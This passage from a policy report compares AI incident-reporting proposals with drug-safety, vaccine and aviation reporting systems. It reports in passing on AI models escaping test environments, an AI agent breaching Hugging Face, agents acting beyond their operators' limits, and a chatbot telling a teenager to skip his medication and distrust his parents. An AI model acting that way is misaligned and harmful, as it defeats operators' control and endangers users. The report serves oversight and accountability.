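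The attorney general might be more useful. California law requires the attorney general to run a hotline for people with information about possible violations of the law by companies, and to refer calls to the right authority, according to staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the mother would need to suspect that the company had broken a law, and she may have no way of knowing whether it had. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that misrepresent how safe their AI systems are. Her account could help if the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers. Either office might open a case, but neither route is designed to collect similar accounts from other families and work out how often the chatbot does this.

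The mother already has the right to report to Cal OES. To make that right useful, California would have to widen the definition or create a separate channel, with its own staff, for everyday harms. A separate channel seems more sensible, because an emergency office may not be the best place to handle thousands of complaints about chatbots.

### Making developers report more

Arnold and Llerena, like the think tank GovAI, worry mainly that developers can legally say nothing about most of what goes wrong inside their companies, where the public cannot see it. Who may report incidents concerns them less.

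In September 2026, GovAI recommended that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Suppose a model escapes its test environment, and an engineer happens to notice and shuts it down. Nobody is hurt, so current state law doesn't require the company to report it, but another developer's model might escape the same way the following week.

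Arnold and Llerena explain that internal use matters because developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. If companies use those models to speed up their own research, the gap between what they have and what the public has seen may grow. The public cannot report on a model it does not know exists, so for incidents with these models, governments need developers' reports and employees who are free to speak.

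The two proposals also try to make the reports more informative. GovAI proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Knowing whose agent was involved would also help victims, since Hugging Face could not name the company behind its intruder. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to investigate. Agencies could also change the reporting rules over time, because some kinds of event will stop being worth reporting once everyone understands them.

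This would cost companies more, and Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden. A developer in the middle of an emergency could send a short notice and give the details later. That would largely meet the trade groups' objection that nobody may know all the facts within 15 days. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could sometimes anonymise and combine them. Arnold and Llerena also warn against tying reports to the results of risk assessments without a minimum standard for those assessments, since a company could then avoid reporting by assessing risks less carefully.

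The main disagreement with the industry is over near misses. The Frontier Model Forum fears that broad mandatory rules would discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements. But so far the members have shared this information only with each other, and the Forum is still exploring how to include governments. As a compromise, GovAI proposes making near-miss reports mandatory while piloting safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. The delays in telling Australia and the Philadelphia police make it hard to argue that officials can rely on voluntary disclosure alone.

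European experience supports the call for investigations. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened its own investigation. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but GovAI says the limited scope of these voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. Critics quoted by CyberScoop question why AI companies rely on a few small research groups for this work instead of established incident-response firms.

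Under these reforms, officials would have learned of the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to argue about catastrophic risk. The reforms would not help the mother in Fresno unless regulators also widened the rules to cover harm to individual users.

### Federal policy

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by AI models. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state has a law on data breaches. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it under either kind of rule if no data leaked and investors were unaffected.

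The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024, would have set up a national database of voluntary incident reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers. It did not become law. By September 2026, Merken and Scarcella were describing a newer bill that would instead require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

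The White House has also focused on developers. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident involving their models immediately and to repair the damage quickly. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. No general federal law requires developers to make these reports.

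The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for these systems. It defines a control incident, separately from a near miss, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident can meet this definition without causing harm, involving deception or affecting anyone outside the company. The visa applications would probably count as a control incident, and the Hugging Face breach almost certainly would.

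A company that followed these practices would tell officials far more than SB 53 requires. It would notify the government, coordinate with affected parties and share information publicly. The practices also encourage companies to work with independent auditors. But they are voluntary, and they concern agents that escape their operators' control, so they would not normally apply to a chatbot's harmful advice to a teenager.

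Outsiders do have a small role. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set up channels for affected third parties to report control incidents. A police force that received a false tip from an AI agent could use such a channel if it could work out which company to contact. The developer would then decide whether to tell the government.

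## What public reporting has achieved in medicine, aviation and AI

Supporters of public reporting say users notice harms that companies miss, while sceptics worry that users' reports are too unreliable to be worth reading. Medicine offers the best evidence on both points. The United States has accepted reports of side effects directly from patients since the 1960s, and researchers in Britain have compared patients' reports with those from health professionals.

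### Drug safety reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medicines and other products through its MedWatch programme. Manufacturers are required to report, while patients and clinicians can report voluntarily using forms on the FDA website. The California Report used drug safety as one of its models for hybrid reporting.

A manufacturer must also pass on what its customers tell it, as NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a US government guide for patient groups, explains. If a woman phones a drug company to say that its tablets made her faint, the company must report it. The FDA separates urgent company reports from the rest, as Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* describes. A report is "expedited" if the reaction was serious and the drug's label does not already mention it, so new dangers get attention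 before familiar ones.

The FDA received 2,359,318 reports about drugs and biological products in 2022, the highest yearly total so far, according to *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026). The 2025 total had reached 2,081,379 by last March, with reports still coming in. Over the database's history, 48% of reports came from consumers and other people who are not health professionals. Health professionals account for 49%, but that figure is harder to interpret because the FDA's new dashboard includes manufacturers' reports in it.

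Handling millions of reports a year costs less than one might expect. The FDA said in March 2026 that it had been processing about 6 million reports a year on everything it regulates, in seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to operate, or roughly $6 a report. That figure covers running the databases, but an AI agency would also need people to investigate the reported incidents.

### What patients notice

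Britain's drug regulator opened its Yellow Card Scheme to patients in 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2011) compared 5,180 reports sent by patients over the next two years with 20,949 sent by health professionals in the same period. Patients described their reactions in more detail and more often explained how the reactions had affected their lives. The two groups classed a similar proportion of reports as serious, although professionals sent more reports of reactions that put someone in hospital, threatened their life or killed them.

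Only about a tenth of the combinations of drug and reaction appeared in both the patients' and the professionals' reports. When researchers added the patients' reports to the professionals', they found 47 possible serious reactions that were missing from the official product information. These were statistical leads, and the researchers did not count how many proved to be real or how many injuries the warnings prevented. But they are good evidence that patients report things professionals leave out.

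Patients' reports can help identify side effects that their doctors have not recognised. Specialists examined 212 combinations of drug and reaction, reported mostly by patients, in the World Health Organization's global database. They issued eight safety signals, five of them about suspected side effects that the labels did not mention. One signal concerned panic attacks in people taking levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine. The labels listed trembling and a racing heart, but neither patients nor doctors had recognised that these could amount to a panic attack, which a lower dose might have stopped. The specialists had ranked the combinations beforehand to find promising ones, so a random selection of reports should not be expected to produce signals at the same rate.

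Patients are slower to report than professionals. In the Yellow Card data, the median patient reported 104 days after the reaction, compared with 28 days for professionals. Four years after the scheme opened to patients, only 8.5% of the British public had heard of it.

Professionals also leave many side effects unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covers 37 studies from hospitals and general practices in 12 countries. Each study compared the side effects researchers found through intensive data collection with those reported to an official system. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was still 85% in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

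The share of cases that go unreported varies too widely for a regulator to estimate the true number of injuries by multiplying its reports by a fixed amount. If 82% of cases go unreported, there are between five and six cases for every report, but if 98% do, there are 50. The regulator can still spot an unusual pattern among the few reports it receives.

### Are the reports too noisy?

Opening a reporting system to the public brings in many minor complaints. A 2012 EU law required every member state to accept patients' reports, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the later growth in the EU's database mainly to non-serious reports from people who were not health professionals.

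But a company's involvement does not guarantee a better report. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* cites a US comparison that checked whether each report gave the patient's age and sex, the date of the event and at least one medical term. Of the reports that consumers and clinicians sent directly to the FDA, 86.2% had all four, compared with 41.4% of manufacturers' reports. Clinicians' reports may have raised the 86.2% figure, and a complete report can still be wrong.

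The wording of a reporting form affects how much information people provide. The FDA's general form included the question "Event Abated After Use Stopped or Dose Reduced?" In 2013 the agency introduced a consumer version, in which it asked whether the problem stopped after the person stopped using the product or reduced the dose. According to the regulatory news service RAPS, FDA officials later found that consumers using the new form supplied more information about the patient, the product and the event.

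Nobody can investigate each of two million reports a year, so analysts use statistics to decide which ones to read closely. One common measure, which researchers used on the Yellow Card data, is the proportional reporting ratio. It is the share of one product's reports that name a particular harm, divided by the share of all other products' reports that name the same harm.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, 30 of which mention fainting, and 10,000 reports about other drugs, 50 of which mention fainting. Fainting appears in 3% of the reports about the new drug and 0.5% of the reports about the others, so it is reported six times as often for the new drug, relative to all reports. Analysts would then read the 30 reports, ask for medical records and check whether patients recovered when they stopped taking the drug.

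The ratio does not show that the drug causes fainting, because doctors may prescribe it mainly to frail people who were likely to faint anyway. The ratio also doesn't show how often patients on the drug faint. Thirty cases among 3,000 patients would be one in 100, and thirty among 3 million would be one in 100,000, but the ratio would be 6 in both cases.

Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a television report about fainting prompted 70 more people to report it, fainting would account for 100 of the drug's 1,070 reports and the ratio would rise to nearly 19, even though the drug had not changed. Irrelevant complaints can lower the ratio. If 9,000 people used the same system to complain about the drug's price, fainting would account for only 30 of 10,000 reports, the ratio would fall to 0.6, and the warning would disappear.

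Combining patients' and professionals' Yellow Card reports produced 508 new statistical signals but hid 278 that had been visible when researchers analysed the groups separately. Twelve of the hidden signals concerned potentially serious reactions not listed in the product information. Analysing the reports both together and separately would guard against this. For chatbots, it would also help to separate injury complaints from billing complaints before running any analysis.

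### What happens when raw reports are public

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows both the value of open reporting and the trouble it can cause. Anyone can submit a report, and the reports are widely available.

Public reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) gave officials early warning of severe allergic reactions to Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine and rare blood clots after Johnson & Johnson's, according to Medical Xpress (2021). When someone reports a serious event, government scientists contact that person for more information and medical records. They can then use other data to measure the risk, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on nine large healthcare organisations, as Consumer Reports describes.

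People who want to discredit vaccines often don't investigate the reports they cite. Settles (2021), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined an Instagram post that announced a 6,000% increase in reported vaccine deaths in early 2021, when the country was vaccinating millions of people against COVID-19. Science Feedback, another fact-checker, points out that healthcare providers had to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, even if they did not know whether the vaccine had caused it. Reports would therefore have risen sharply however safe the vaccines were.

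People misused VAERS reports long before social media. Susan Ellenberg, who oversaw VAERS at the FDA from 1993 to 2004, told The Washington Informer that an anti-vaccination group used to look for the vaccine batches with the most reports and call them dangerous "hot lots". Larger batches normally draw more reports because more people receive them.

Disclaimers have not stopped people from misusing VAERS data. Techdirt reported that in June 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wrote to the journal *Toxicology Reports* demanding to know why it had retracted a 2021 paper on vaccines and sudden infant death that relied on VAERS. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2023) suggested renaming the system "Vaccine Safety Watch" and describing its data as raw and unconfirmed.

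California's confidentiality rule avoids this problem, but it also stops outside researchers from looking for patterns that officials have missed. The FDA, by contrast, now publishes reports in real time. BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily* notes that the agency warns readers it cannot be certain a suspected drug caused the event. An AI agency could take a middle course by publishing reports after a basic check, alongside the number of people who use each product.

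### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

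The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on warnings like that one. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report near misses and unsafe conditions, often including their own errors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power over airlines or pilots' licences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls it the gold standard for voluntary reporting systems and says NASA's independence helped win the trust of people who file reports.

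NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation by other means, it will normally not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a good reason to report it promptly.

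Aviation's incident reporting has brought in more than two million reports. But we can learn little from this about chatbot users, because almost everyone who reports is trained. Unlike a teenager who gets bad advice from a chatbot, a pilot knows what should have happened, can describe what went wrong in terms other pilots understand, and may lose their licence and their living if they stay silent and someone finds out.

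The closest equivalents in AI to the people who report aviation incidents are developers' own engineers and outside researchers who find flaws. An engineer who let a model escape from a test might report it to an independent body if doing so protected them from punishment, and so might a researcher who broke a company's terms of service to find a flaw. Aviation is therefore strong evidence for protecting these people and for GovAI's proposal to protect companies that report near misses early, but much weaker evidence for a general public hotline.

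### What AI incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database was modelled on aviation's databases, and anyone can submit an incident through a web form. It accepts alleged harms and near misses involving AI, but each submission must cite published material, usually a news story. Volunteers and staff review submissions and group stories about the same event. AIAAIC, a similar repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, also takes public submissions, which its editors check. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that instead uses software to find and group news stories about AI incidents and hazards.

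In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Shaffer Shane's figure of more than 10,000 incidents in the news since 2014 is over ten times as high. These totals depend heavily on how a database finds stories, what it accepts as an incident and when it treats two stories as one event, so neither measures how often AI causes harm.

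The AI Incident Database depends on a few dedicated people. Most submitters have sent one report, while a handful have sent hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former editors. One of these editors told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones became repetitive or time ran out. The database includes seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that tries to locate gunfire from sound recordings. That number may partly reflect what a small team of editors chose to submit.

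Companies rarely take part in the database. In 2023 the editors began labelling official responses from the companies that built or used the AI system. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this label, covering 48 incidents, but 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded what victims, politicians or other outsiders had said, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. Only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Even in these five, the companies said they intended to learn but did not explain what they would do differently.

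Because the database relies on news stories, it misses harms that are private, ordinary or hard to prove. News outlets will cover a deepfake of a film star but probably not a wrongly rejected loan application. Almost all the database's sources are in English. Richards and colleagues also note that news stories usually lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid repeating a failure, so the database has not done for AI what accident investigations did for aviation. It is more useful as a record of how companies, victims and legislators react when something goes wrong.

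To make incident records easier to compare, the OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, including what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and what the AI system was doing. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. In draft guidance that September, the European Commission said it wanted its own approach to serious incidents to fit with the framework. But the framework is voluntary, and neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires anyone to use it. California's form has only four items and collects far less information than the framework does.

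### Complaints that come straight from users

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already receives complaints about chatbots. *WIRED* reported in October 2025 that 200 complaints received between November 2022 and August 2025 mentioned ChatGPT. Many were about everyday annoyances, such as trouble cancelling a subscription, but several described delusions or paranoia. A mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT had advised her son not to take his prescribed medication and told him his parents were dangerous.

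These complaints include the kind of account that news databases tend to miss, from someone close to a private harm that no journalist had covered. They also support the worry about noise, because the serious cases were mixed in with complaints about billing. But 200 complaints in almost three years is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and an official could have read them all in a day or two. At that volume, the FTC's problem would be too few useful reports, and most users probably never thought of writing to it.

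People can post on a public forum, like the Reddit one that Dai and colleagues studied, without knowing about a government form, but it is hard to ask them for records later.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The duty to pass on customers' complaints would be the most useful thing to copy from medicine. People who have a bad experience with a chatbot are more likely to tell the company than a state emergency office they have never heard of. But some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred. China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems since 2023. If California also required developers to forward serious complaints, the mother in Fresno could contact the company and her report would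 still reach the state.

Plain forms and follow-up calls should also carry over easily to AI. The proportional reporting ratio is harder to transfer because AI products change fast. A medicine can stay the same for decades, but OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update within days. If chatbot users took as long to report as the median Yellow Card patient, their reports would arrive more than three months after the faulty version had gone. Many users would not know which version they had used, so an agency would need developers to look it up.

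In other ways, AI incidents should be easier to study than side effects. Drug regulators do not know exactly how many people take a medicine, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can count its users. A patient can seldom prove what a tablet did inside their body, whereas a chatbot user can often save the whole conversation. Someone could edit a transcript before sending it, but the company could check it against its own logs if it had kept them and the user agreed. The conversation still wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused what the person did next. To establish that, investigators would need to talk to the user, the family or a doctor, as vaccine officials do.
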